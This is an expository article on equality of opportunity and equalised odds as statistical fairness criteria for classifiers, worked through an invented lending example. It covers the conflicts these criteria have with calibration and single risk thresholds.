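# Equality of Opportunity as a Fairness Criterion for Classifiers, and Why Its Guarantees Depend on Stable Covariates

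## Classifiers, groups and error rates

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes using recorded facts about them. Lenders use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and employers and universities use them to choose among applicants. Since anti-discrimination law covers many of these decisions, computer scientists have looked for statistical tests of whether a classifier treats groups of people alike. One such test, equality of opportunity, applies only to people who would merit the favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay, and requires the classifier to accept the same share of them in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), along with a stricter test, equalised odds, which extends the comparison to people who would not repay. Both tests describe how a classifier behaves on one population, so an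 unchanged classifier that once passed can fail when the mix of applicants changes.

### A lender's predictions

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its record for each applicant includes income, existing debts and length of credit history. Statisticians call these facts covariates or features, and X stands for all of them together. The label Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 for an applicant who repays and Y = 0 for one who defaults. The protected attribute A gives the applicant's group, for instance by sex or race. The lender uses the records of past borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, to fit a model that estimates Y from X, or from X and A.

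The model outputs a score, usually an estimate of the probability of repayment. The lender picks a threshold and accepts everyone who scores above it. The resulting prediction is written Ŷ, and Ŷ = 1 means that the lender accepts. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains why this procedure is so common. With full knowledge of the population, the rule with the lowest expected loss compares each applicant's probability of repayment with a cutoff that depends only on the loss from each kind of mistake. In the chapter's credit example, a default loses six times as much as a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even when the probability of repayment p satisfies p = 6(1 − p), which puts the threshold at 6/7, or about 86%.

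The table below gives invented counts for one year of applications from two groups, a and b, with a single threshold for everyone. We assume the lender can find out how every applicant would have behaved, including those it refused.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 720 | 300 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 200 |
| Would default, accepted | 60 | 100 |
| Would default, refused | 140 | 400 |
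| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that repays. It is 80% in group a (800 of 1,000) and 50% in group b (500 of 1,000). The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of repayers whom the lender accepts. It is 90% in group a (720 of 800) and 60% in group b (300 of 500). The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of defaulters whom the lender accepts. It is 30% in group a (60 of 200) and 20% in group b (100 of 500).

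Both rates divide by the number of people with a given outcome. A lender can instead see from its loan book the share of accepted people who repay, which is 720 of 780 in group a (92%) and 300 of 400 in group b (75%). It can't see from the loan book that creditworthy applicants had a 40% risk of refusal in group b and a 10% risk in group a. *Classification* warns that people who build models of default often count default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. With Y = 1 for repayment, a false positive is a bad loan and a false negative is a good customer whom the lender turned away.

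A lower threshold admits more repayers and more defaulters. If the lender lowers the cutoff for group b until it accepts 450 of the 500 repayers, and 250 of the 500 defaulters are then accepted too, the true positive rate rises from 60% to 90% and the false positive rate from 20% to 50%. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing) plots these two rates for every possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. It runs from the corner where the lender accepts nobody to the corner where it accepts everybody. A score that carries no information about repayment produces the diagonal between those corners, and better scores produce curves closer to the upper left. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly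 chosen defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Each group has its own ROC curve. In the example, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 90% is 30% for group a and 50% for group b, so the score separates repayers from defaulters less well in group b.

### Leaving out the protected attribute

Keeping A out of the model is an unreliable way to prevent discrimination, because X usually carries much of the information in A. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness, or blindness, and had largely given up on it by 2016 for this reason. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls the problem redundant encoding. A well-known form of it is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of the people who live there. The discrimination can also be unintended. *Discrimination,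 artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of a bank whose system learns, from twenty years of data with no mention of skin colour, that people from one postal code tended to default. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) adds surnames and occupations to the features that can stand in for a group.

Many features that each reveal little about group membership A can together predict it accurately, as *Classification* illustrates with browsing histories. Suppose that each feature follows a normal distribution within each group, that the two groups' means are 0.2 standard deviations apart, and that the features are independent within each group. If the groups are of equal size, the best guess of A from k such features is right with probability Φ(0.1√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54% with one feature,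 84% with a hundred, and 98% with four hundred.

Credit files hold far fewer fields than browsing histories and can reveal little about a person's gender. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, tried to predict gender from the other fields of 30,000 Taiwanese credit records. Their best AUC was 0.65, so the model would correctly rank a random woman and a random man about two times in three. They took this as proof that gender bias persists in the credit models, but the signal is too weak to support that conclusion. Their audit found only negligible gaps between men's and women's error rates.

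A lender could also delete the proxies, but a feature can be both a proxy for a group and a good predictor. Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which helps predict repayment but also tracks age, a prohibited basis for lending decisions in the United States. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out that income, credit score and debt all correlate with race in the United States. Lenders routinely use them, and a model without any of these features would have little information left for predicting repayment.

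Ignoring A can even cause errors, because the same fact may mean different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues imagined one group that steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, and another that does the reverse. An organisation that ignores group and looks for talent among finance students will pick the less talented members of the first group.

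A lending rule that ignores race can still accept racial groups at very different rates. American credit records contained no entry for race, but a cutoff at the median of the TransRisk score, a commercial credit score, would have accepted 54.9% of non-Hispanic white people and 14.6% of Black people in the 2003 sample used in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Different acceptance rates do not by themselves prove unfair treatment, since repayment differed too. But Hardt and colleagues, who worked with TransRisk data from the same report, found that with one cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default qualified much less often than white or Asian people who would not default. The single cutoff also preserved 99.3% of the profit that a lender could make by setting the most profitable cutoff for each race.

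Blindness also makes such gaps hard to find, because nobody can fill in the table's columns without knowing A. The Federal Reserve noted that in 2007 American creditors generally could not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, so it had to take race from Social Security data for its own study.

### Equal acceptance rates

Demographic parity, the other established answer, is a condition on results. It requires that the lender accept the same share of each group, whatever their labels:

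P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The lender in the table falls well short, with rates of 78% and 40%. The lower rate is 51% of the higher, so the lender would also fail a looser version that requires only 80%, a threshold that some researchers connect with the "80% rule" in American discrimination law.

Dwork and colleagues granted that parity neutralises redundant encodings, since no combination of features can then produce different acceptance rates across groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement has made the labels untrustworthy. Parity has an advantage there because it does not use Y.

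Where the labels are sound, however, parity's ignoring Y is a serious defect. Suppose the lender accepts 400 people from each group in the table. From group a it takes 400 of the 800 repayers, and from group b it takes 400 of the 500 defaulters. Both acceptance rates are 40%, so parity holds, but no creditworthy applicant from group b gets a loan and every borrower from group b will default. Dwork and colleagues called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the group's bad track record can then be used to justify turning it away in future. Hardt and colleagues observed that something similar arises naturally, without malice, when a lender has little training data on one group. If the lender chooses well in group a and more or less at random in group b, about 200 of its 400 borrowers from group b will default.

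Parity also rules out perfect prediction, Ŷ = Y, which would accept 800 people from group a and 500 from group b. To equalise the shares, the lender would have to refuse 300 people in group a who would repay, accept 300 in group b who would default, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues considered this a decisive objection, arguing that a prediction that matches everyone's actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory. Their argument depends on the label being accurate, but the conflict is common because base rates differ. The Federal Reserve found that 28% of all people in its sample, and 65.9% of Black people, had at least one account go bad within eighteen months. That measure is broad and includes debts held by collection agencies; for newly opened accounts, the figure for Black people was 21.7%. Using the broad measure as their label, Hardt and colleagues calculated that demographic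 parity would leave a lender with 69.8% of its maximum profit.

Dwork and colleagues proposed treating similar individuals similarly, which requires a measure of how alike any two applicants are for the purpose of the loan. Hardt and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily supply such a measure, and instead compared acceptance rates among people with the same label Y.

### Source and target populations

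Each rate in the table describes a particular set of applicants. The training data came from the source population, and the lender uses the classifier on the target population. Supervised learning, the fitting of models to labelled examples, ordinarily assumes that the two populations are the same, so that next year's applicants will have the same mix of groups and records as last year's, and the same chance of repayment for each kind of record. *Classification* acknowledges that this idealises a great deal, because a probability distribution is fixed while human populations change, sometimes rapidly. A lender can break the assumption by opening in a new city, advertising to younger people, or keeping an old model through a recession.

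Covariate shift changes the distribution of X and A but not the probability of Y given X and A. For example, a lender may begin to attract younger applicants, while people with a given record and group remain as likely to repay as before. Label shift within groups changes base rates but not the distribution of X given Y and A. This would happen if a recession caused some members of a group to default who would otherwise have repaid, but the distribution of records stayed the same among repayers and among defaulters.

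## What equalised odds and equal opportunity require

Hardt and colleagues defined equalised odds as a condition of independence. A prediction Ŷ satisfies it, with respect to the protected attribute A and the label Y, if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. In lending, this means that someone who already knows whether an applicant would repay learns nothing more about the lender's decision from the applicant's group. When Ŷ and Y take only the values 0 and 1, the condition comes down to two equations, which must hold for every pair of groups a and b:

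P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

The equation with Y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal, and the equation with Y = 0 does the same for the false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the equation with Y = 1.

The lender in the earlier table fails both criteria, with true positive rates of 90% for group a and 60% for group b, and false positive rates of 30% and 20%. If it lowers the cutoff for group b until 90% of that group's repayers get loans, it satisfies equal opportunity. It still fails equalised odds, because it then accepts 50% of the defaulters in group b but 30% of those in group a.

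Neither criterion requires equal acceptance rates. Equalised odds allows Ŷ to depend on A, but only through Y. For example, a lender satisfies equalised odds if it accepts 90% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default in both groups. If 80% of group a and 50% of group b would repay, that lender accepts 78% of group a and 60% of group b.

Equal opportunity is the weaker criterion, so it leaves the lender freer to use its better information about group a. There is also a moral case for it. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in the textbook that Hardt later wrote with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan and that also contains *Classification*, argues that unjustly denying someone an opportunity or their freedom is usually a more serious error than being too lenient. It adds that the harm from leniency depends on the total number of such errors, whichever group they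 fall in. The chapter's example is bail, where the harm from releasing someone who reoffends falls on the public. The argument is weaker for loans, because a default also damages the borrower's own credit record.

### Scores and gaps

A score R satisfies equalised odds if it is independent of A given Y, meaning that each threshold gives the same false and true positive rates in every group. The groups therefore have identical ROC curves, and a classifier that uses any single cutoff for all groups also satisfies equalised odds.

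Two curves can also look the same on a plot without being identical in this sense, because the same point may correspond to a threshold of 600 in one group and 650 in the other. Hardt and colleagues called such curves matching. A lender with matching curves can reach equalised odds, but only by setting a separate threshold for each group.

Exact equality is rare in real data, so researchers report how far a classifier falls short. The equal opportunity gap is the absolute difference between two groups' true positive rates, which is 30 percentage points for the lender in the table. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats this difference as the standard measure of equal opportunity. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used the absolute differences in false positive and false negative rates, and counted equalised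 odds as satisfied when both are zero. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the lender's gap in false negative rates is also 30 points.

A common measure of how far a classifier departs from equalised odds is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. With more than two groups, it is the largest difference in either rate between any pair. For the lender, this measure is 30 points at first. Lowering the cutoff for group b closes the gap in true positive rates but widens the gap in false positive rates from 10 points to 20, so the measure falls to 20.

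A regulator or designer can also set a tolerance ε. In *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023), ε-equality of opportunity requires that the advantaged group's true positive rate exceed the disadvantaged group's by no more than ε. The condition is one-sided, so the disadvantaged group's rate may be higher by any amount. Imposing the condition in both directions limits the absolute gap to ε.

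These figures are all sample estimates, whereas Hardt and colleagues assumed the true rates were known. With 800 repayers in group a and 500 in group b, a 95% confidence interval for the lender's gap is about 25 to 35 points. With a tenth as many applicants, it would be about 15 to 45 points. The method in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints* accounts for this sampling error by requiring the inequality to hold on every reweighting of the sample within a set distance of the original, so a model is less likely to satisfy it by chance.

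### Who pays for poor predictions

A perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y) satisfies both criteria whatever the base rates, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Neither criterion therefore forces a lender to make avoidable mistakes. Hardt and colleagues added that the criteria become easier to meet as the predictor gets more accurate. This holds as accuracy approaches perfection, but not for every improvement along the way, since better data about group a alone would widen the gap between groups. Useless predictors can also satisfy equalised odds, as when a lender accepts everyone, nobody, or a random 40% of each group.

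Their more original argument is about who bears the burden of a poor score. With one cutoff for everyone, creditworthy people in group b bear it when the lender refuses them, and they can do nothing to improve the score. Equal opportunity is meant to shift that burden to the lender, which has to accept more defaults in group b to reach the creditworthy people there. The lender can then reduce its losses by investing in better data and models.

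We can test this on the invented lender. Suppose a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, and count the profit on one repaid loan as 1. The single cutoff brings in 720 − 2 × 60 = 600 from group a and 300 − 2 × 100 = 100 from group b. To close the gap in approval rates among repayers, the lender can lower the cutoff for group b, as before. It can also raise the cutoff for group a until only 480 of that group's 800 repayers get loans, along with, say, 10 defaulters.

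| | True positive rates (a, b) | Profit from a | Profit from b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 90%, 60% | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Lower cutoff for group b | 90%, 90% | 600 | −50 | 550 |
| Higher cutoff for group a | 60%, 60% | 460 | 100 | 560 |

Raising the cutoff for group a is slightly cheaper. It reduces the equal opportunity gap to zero by refusing 240 more creditworthy people in group a, and helps nobody in group b. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down, and argues that many fairness measures encourage it because they depend only on how performance is distributed between groups. The definition of equal opportunity allows it. The cost moves to the lender as intended only if another rule forbids the lender from lowering any group's true positive rate.

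Now suppose the lender could buy records that made its score as accurate in group b as in group a, so that in either group it could accept 60% of repayers and 5% of defaulters, or 90% and 30%. Without the rule, it would accept 90% of repayers in group a and 60% in group b and earn 850, which is 150 more than it earned with the old data. Under equal opportunity, it would accept 90% of repayers in both groups and earn 750, which is 190 more than the most it could earn under the rule with the old data. The rule therefore makes the records more valuable to the lender, but most of that value would exist without the rule. The rule has a larger effect on how the lender uses the records, because only under the rule would it use them to lend to 150 more creditworthy people in group b.

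The incentive also depends on the size of the group. If group b had 100 members, lowering its cutoff would cost the lender 15 instead of 150, and expensive research into so few people would hardly pay for itself. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that equalised odds gives a much stronger incentive in this case. It prevents the lender from predicting any group better than the one it predicts worst, so poor predictions for a small group can reduce accuracy for everyone else. But it creates this incentive by levelling down, so creditworthy people in every other group get worse predictions until the lender improves its predictions for the worst-predicted group.

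Whether spending money can improve a model's predictions depends on why they are inaccurate. Chen and colleagues split the gap in error rates between groups into three parts. Bias is the error of a model too simple to fit a group, and a more flexible model can remove it. Variance is the error from training on one particular sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features, and only new features can reduce it. They proved that if noise differs between the groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets more information or accepts extra bias or variance. In experiments on census incomes, deaths in intensive care and book reviews, collecting more data often narrowed the gap with no loss of accuracy.

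For American mortgages, the difference in accuracy between groups comes mostly from the data. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property and lender records. They found that a widely used credit score predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller groups more weight hardly helped. About half of the difference came from sparse credit files, such as those with few past loans or a short history.

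These results support one half of the incentive argument, that better information would do a great deal of good. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. But the argument also depends on the lender being able to get that information, which looks doubtful. A file is thin because its owner has had little credit, and the direct way to add to it is to lend to that person. A lender that does so takes the risk itself, while its competitors can later read the resulting record at the credit bureau.

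Some gaps in error rates would remain however much data were collected. *Relative notions of fairness* gives a hypothetical example in which people default mainly because they unexpectedly lose their jobs, one group holds more precarious jobs, and nobody can predict layoffs when the loan is made. No improvement in data or modelling would then equalise the error rates. The textbook's current case for measuring error rates is more modest than the 2016 argument. *Classification* holds that publishing them by group can encourage better data and models, and that a gap nobody can close is a reason to question using machine learning for that decision.

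Some gap measures can even penalise a lender for gathering more data on a small group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticises a metric from Kearns and colleagues that multiplies a group's disparity by the group's share of the data. A 30-point disparity counts as 3 points for a group that makes up 10% of the data. If the lender then gathers more records, as it should, until the group makes up 20%, the same disparity counts as 6 points. The plain difference in true positive rates avoids this problem because its expected value stays about the same as records are added, and only its margin of error shrinks.

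Applicants also respond to incentives. *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (2018) uses an economic model in which people decide whether to become qualified, and finds that equal opportunity, unlike equalised odds, can leave the groups with different shares of qualified people. In such a model, a person's gain from qualifying is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. After the lender lowers the cutoff for group b, being creditworthy raises an applicant's chance of a loan by 60 percentage points in group a (from 30% to 90%) but by only 40 percentage points in group b (from 50% to 90%).

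### Oblivious criteria

Hardt and colleagues called a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the group and the prediction or score. Equalised odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity are all oblivious. With two groups and binary labels and predictions, you can tell from the eight cells of the lender's table whether a classifier meets each criterion. An outside auditor can therefore check a commercial credit score against outcomes even though the formula behind it is usually secret.

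However, an oblivious criterion does not depend on how the numbers came about. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of a random half of one group no longer applying for loans. None of the group's rates change, so a bank that discouraged them from applying would still satisfy the criterion.

Hardt and colleagues proved a deeper limitation by constructing two populations. In both, each group contains half of the people, and A and Y take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 to shorten the formulas.

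In the profiling population, the probability of a label y in group a is 1/(1 + exp(−2ay)), so about 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay. The lender has two features. X₁ gives away the applicant's group and adds nothing else about repayment; the authors suggested the languages spoken at home, and set X₁ = A. X₂, such as a record of financial activity, is Y plus random noise from a standard normal distribution, so it is related to the group only through Y. By Bayes' rule,

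P(Y = 1 | X₁, X₂) = 1/(1 + exp(−2(X₁ + X₂))),

and the most accurate score is R* = X₁ + X₂. Two people with the same financial record get scores that are two points apart because they belong to different groups. The obvious remedy is to drop X₁. The remaining score, R̃ = X₂, satisfies equalised odds.

In the wealth population, the lender uses one feature, the applicant's wealth X₃. The chance of repaying depends only on wealth and equals 1/(1 + exp(−2X₃)), so equally wealthy people from different groups are equally likely to repay. But the groups differ in wealth. In group a, wealth is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2a)) and a − 1 otherwise. The most accurate score, R* = X₃, does not use group membership, but it fails equalised odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender has to use group membership, with the score R̃ = X₃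 − A. A member of the richer group then needs two more units of wealth than a member of the poorer group to get the same score.

Most people would judge these two lenders differently, yet the joint distribution of Y, A, R* and R̃ is the same in both populations. In group a of the profiling population, the score R* is a + Y plus noise. Since Y = 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2a)), the score is normal around a + 1 with that probability and around a − 1 otherwise. Wealth has the same distribution in group a of the wealth population. Given the score and the group, the probability of repaying is 1/(1 + exp(−2R*)) in both populations. These facts determine the joint distribution of Y, A and R*. Since R̃ equals R* − A in both populations, the joint distribution remains the same when R̃ is included.

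If each lender accepts everyone with R* above zero, then in either population it accepts 97.7% of the repayers in group 1 and 50% of those in group −1, an equal opportunity gap of nearly 48 points. If it uses R̃ with the same cutoff, it accepts 84.1% of repayers and 15.9% of defaulters in both groups. An oblivious test cannot reject the profiling score while passing the wealth score.

Looking at the features does not settle the matter either. Because the distributions agree, both accounts of where the data came from can fit a single data set that contains X₁, X₂ and X₃, with X₃ = X₁ + X₂. Telling the accounts apart requires knowledge from outside the data about what the features mean and what causes what.

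The criterion cannot detect discriminatory conduct, since it gives the same result whether or not the lender profiled anyone, but it can still measure burden. Half of the creditworthy people in group −1 are refused credit in either population, and it makes little difference to them whether the reason was their language or their family's lack of money. *Classification* defends comparing error rates on these grounds, as a way to ask who bears the burden of misclassification.

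Hardt and colleagues cautioned that satisfying their criterion, or any other oblivious one, does not conclusively prove fairness, and that violating it does not prove unfairness. They offered it as a way to find and measure possible problems, which people who know the relevant field must then investigate.

### The philosophical idea behind the name

In political philosophy, equality of opportunity is about which inequalities are acceptable. John Rawls held that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects of reaching desirable positions, whatever background they were born into. Economists have formalised this by letting c stand for a person's circumstances, for which they should not be held responsible, and e for everything that may legitimately make a difference. They call e effort, although it includes talent. Rawls's condition is that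 among people with the same e, the distribution of benefits is the same for every c.

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) worked out what must be true for a classifier's error rates to express Rawlsian equality of opportunity. They defined D as the benefit a person deserves for effort alone, and the person's advantage from a decision as the benefit received minus D. A Rawlsian classifier gives people with equal D the same distribution of advantage in every group.

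Suppose the benefit a person receives is the decision, Ŷ, and what they deserve, D, is their label, Y. Their advantage is then Ŷ − Y. Among people with the same Y, advantage varies only with Ŷ, so its distribution is the same in every group exactly when P(Ŷ | Y, A) is the same in every group, which is the definition of equalised odds. Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues defined it, shares its name with the philosophical ideal but covers only people with Y = 1, so it meets half of the Rawlsian condition.

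The derivation depends on the strong assumption that D = Y. This makes everyone who would repay equally deserving of a loan and everyone who would default equally undeserving, and in Rawls's scheme it also requires that circumstances have no influence on Y. Repayment rarely meets that standard. A borrower whose parents can cover a missed instalment may repay when an equally careful borrower from a poor family would default, and equalised odds then treats the first borrower as more deserving. Heidari and colleagues warned that labels reflect, at best, the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have shaped. They would allow equalised odds as a measure of equal opportunity only after someone has examined this assumption for the case at hand.

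Other assumptions about desert lead to other criteria. If everyone deserves the same, so that D is a constant, the Rawlsian condition becomes demographic parity. On this reading, supporters of demographic parity and supporters of equalised odds disagree about whether Y measures what people deserve, and they cannot settle that with statistics.

Luck egalitarians go further than Rawls, because they hold that circumstances also affect how much effort people make. The economist John Roemer therefore proposed measuring a person's effort by their rank within their own group. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. Rawls's condition gives Alice the same prospects as Bob. Roemer's gives her the same prospects as Ben, because each is the more educated of the two people of their sex,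 and it may give Bob worse prospects than Alice. Heidari and colleagues showed that Roemer's version corresponds to a different statistical criterion, equal predictive values, which is related to calibration. This result required them to assume that D = Ŷ, meaning that people deserve treatment according to their predicted risk. They compared this assumption to drink-driving law, which punishes drivers for the risk they take whether or not they crash.

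A criterion that poorly matches the moral assumption can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Heidari and colleagues trained models to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities, and assigned each community a utility based on its predicted and actual crime rates. Keeping average errors similar across two groups of communities left the worse-off group with a much lower average utility than directly maximising that group's utility did. They made up the utility functions for the illustration, so the experiment shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is.

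Some critics object to comparing people who are alike at the moment of decision. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) traces this approach to Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, and argues that such formal equality tends to reproduce existing injustice, because the differences between cases often result from injustice. A lender that treats all repayers alike does nothing about the conditions that leave fewer people in group b able to repay. The paper favours substantive equality, which would change those conditions.

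*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) replies that formal and substantive equality are different values that suit different occasions. Formal criteria aim to measure people's relevant qualifications correctly, while substantive ones adjust for undeserved circumstances or spread the chances to develop. Statistical criteria should therefore be expected to conflict, and whoever uses them has to decide how much weight to give each value in a given decision. This answers the charge that the criterion is useless, but on this view equal true positive rates at the bank still secure only a small part of what Rawls meant by equality of opportunity.

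*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook Hardt co-wrote, calls equality of error rates the hardest of the main statistical criteria to connect rigorously with any moral idea. The best connection it finds is with what it calls the middle view of equal opportunity, which asks decision makers to discount differences caused by past injustice. If groups' base rates differ greatly, circumstances are probably part of the reason, and a classifier that also wrongly refuses one group more often may help keep those circumstances in place. Error rates cannot show whether the classifier causes this effect, and the chapter recommends them only as a starting point for investigating it.

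## Conflicts with calibration, risk thresholds and flawed labels

Equal error rates can conflict with other properties that people reasonably want from a score. The conflict became public in 2016, in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Among those who did, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk label. Northpointe replied that people with a high-risk label reoffended about equally often whatever their race. If Y = 1 stands for not reoffending and a low-risk label counts as acceptance, ProPublica had found an equal opportunity gap. (Researchers on COMPAS usually set Y = 1 for reoffending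 instead.)

Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the property Northpointe was defending led to unequal error rates because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data had reoffended.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's argument works for loans too. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of accepted people who have Y = 1. Let p be a group's base rate, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. As shares of the whole group, the lender accepts p × TPR repayers and (1 − p) × FPR defaulters. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among its borrowers is therefore

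(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p)FPR / (p × TPR).

Chouldechova's identity rearranges this, with the false negative rate FNR = 1 − TPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The invented lender's base rates are 80% in group a and 50% in group b. If both groups have a PPV of 90% and a true positive rate of 90%, the false positive rate is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 40% in group a and 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 10% in group b. Other shared values of PPV and true positive rate would still leave the false positive rate four times as high in group a, because p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, is 4 in group a and 1 in group b. If the lender instead satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, the PPV is 92% in group a and 75% in group b.

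The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if PPV is 100%, since the lender then accepts no defaulters in either group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They required calibration within groups, meaning that in every group, a share r of the people with score r has Y = 1. Without calibration, anyone using the score has a reason to treat people with equal scores differently depending on their group. They also required that repayers have the same average score y in both groups, and defaulters the same average score x. These two balance conditions extend equalised odds from decisions to scores.

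If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the group's base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. This simplifies to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The equation is x = 4(1 − y) for group a and x = 1 − y for group b. Both can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and a lender can meet every condition, for instance by giving everyone the base rate as their score. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only exceptions. They also showed that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers scores from both people and algorithms, and it holds even if the scorer knows the exact probability of repayment for every kind of record.

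### What a lender can combine

Equal opportunity alone avoids part of the conflict because it doesn't constrain the false positive rates. In the example above, PPV and the true positive rate are both 90% in each group, and only the false positive rates differ. A lender's score determines whether it can reach that combination. The invented lender can't, because accepting 90% of the repayers in group b means accepting 50% of the defaulters, not 10%.

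Chouldechova calculated how COMPAS could have given Black and white defendants who did not reoffend the same chance of a high-risk label, while keeping the label equally predictive for both groups. COMPAS would have had to label about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend as low risk.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, studied the same compromise for scores. A calibrated score can have the same average in both groups for people who repay or for people who default, but not for both. If the lender can't improve its predictions for the group it predicts less accurately, it has to make its predictions for the other group less accurate. Pleiss and colleagues showed that no calibrated solution has lower error rates than a crude one, in which the lender ignores the records of randomly chosen people and uses their group's base rate as their score.

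In an example with invented averages, the lender has to discard the records of two thirds of group a to bring the average score of that group's repayers down to the average for repayers in group b.

| | Average score of repayers | Average score of defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Group b | 84% | 16% |
| Group a, all records used | 92% | 32% |
| Group a, two thirds of records ignored | 84% | 64% |

The gap between the two groups' defaulters triples, from 16 points to 48. Pleiss and colleagues saw the same side effect when they equalised one error rate between men and women in census income data. The method failed on COMPAS, because even giving every white defendant the base rate as a score would not have made their scores inaccurate enough. The researchers advised practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

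That advice applies to scores. A lender can keep a calibrated score and still equalise the true positive rates of its decisions by setting a different cutoff for each group. Kleinberg and colleagues noted that Hardt and colleagues avoid the impossibility result because they do not require their yes-or-no predictions to be calibrated. With separate cutoffs, however, two applicants with the same chance of repaying can get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

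### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argued that this difference in treatment is the real unfairness. In their view, a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the protected attribute if it improves accuracy, and then apply one threshold to everybody. In Broward County, for example, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a tool that ignored sex overstated women's risk.

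A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates, because groups differ in how risk is spread among their members. Suppose applicants have either strong records, with a 90% chance of repaying, or weak records, with a 40% chance, and these chances are the same in both groups. As before, a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even at a 67% chance of repayment and accepts only applicants with strong records.

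| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with strong records | 800 | 200 |
| Applicants with weak records | 200 | 800 |
| Base rate | 80% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 4% |

The equal opportunity gap is 54 points, even though the estimates are exact and the lender treats everyone with the same record alike. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. They define discrimination by how people at the margin, near the threshold, are treated, but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it.

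To raise the true positive rate in group b to 90%, the lender would have to accept 675 applicants with weak records, of whom 405 would default. Corbett-Davies and Goel pointed out that such a policy can harm the group it is meant to help, because a borrower who defaults pays fees and loses access to future credit.

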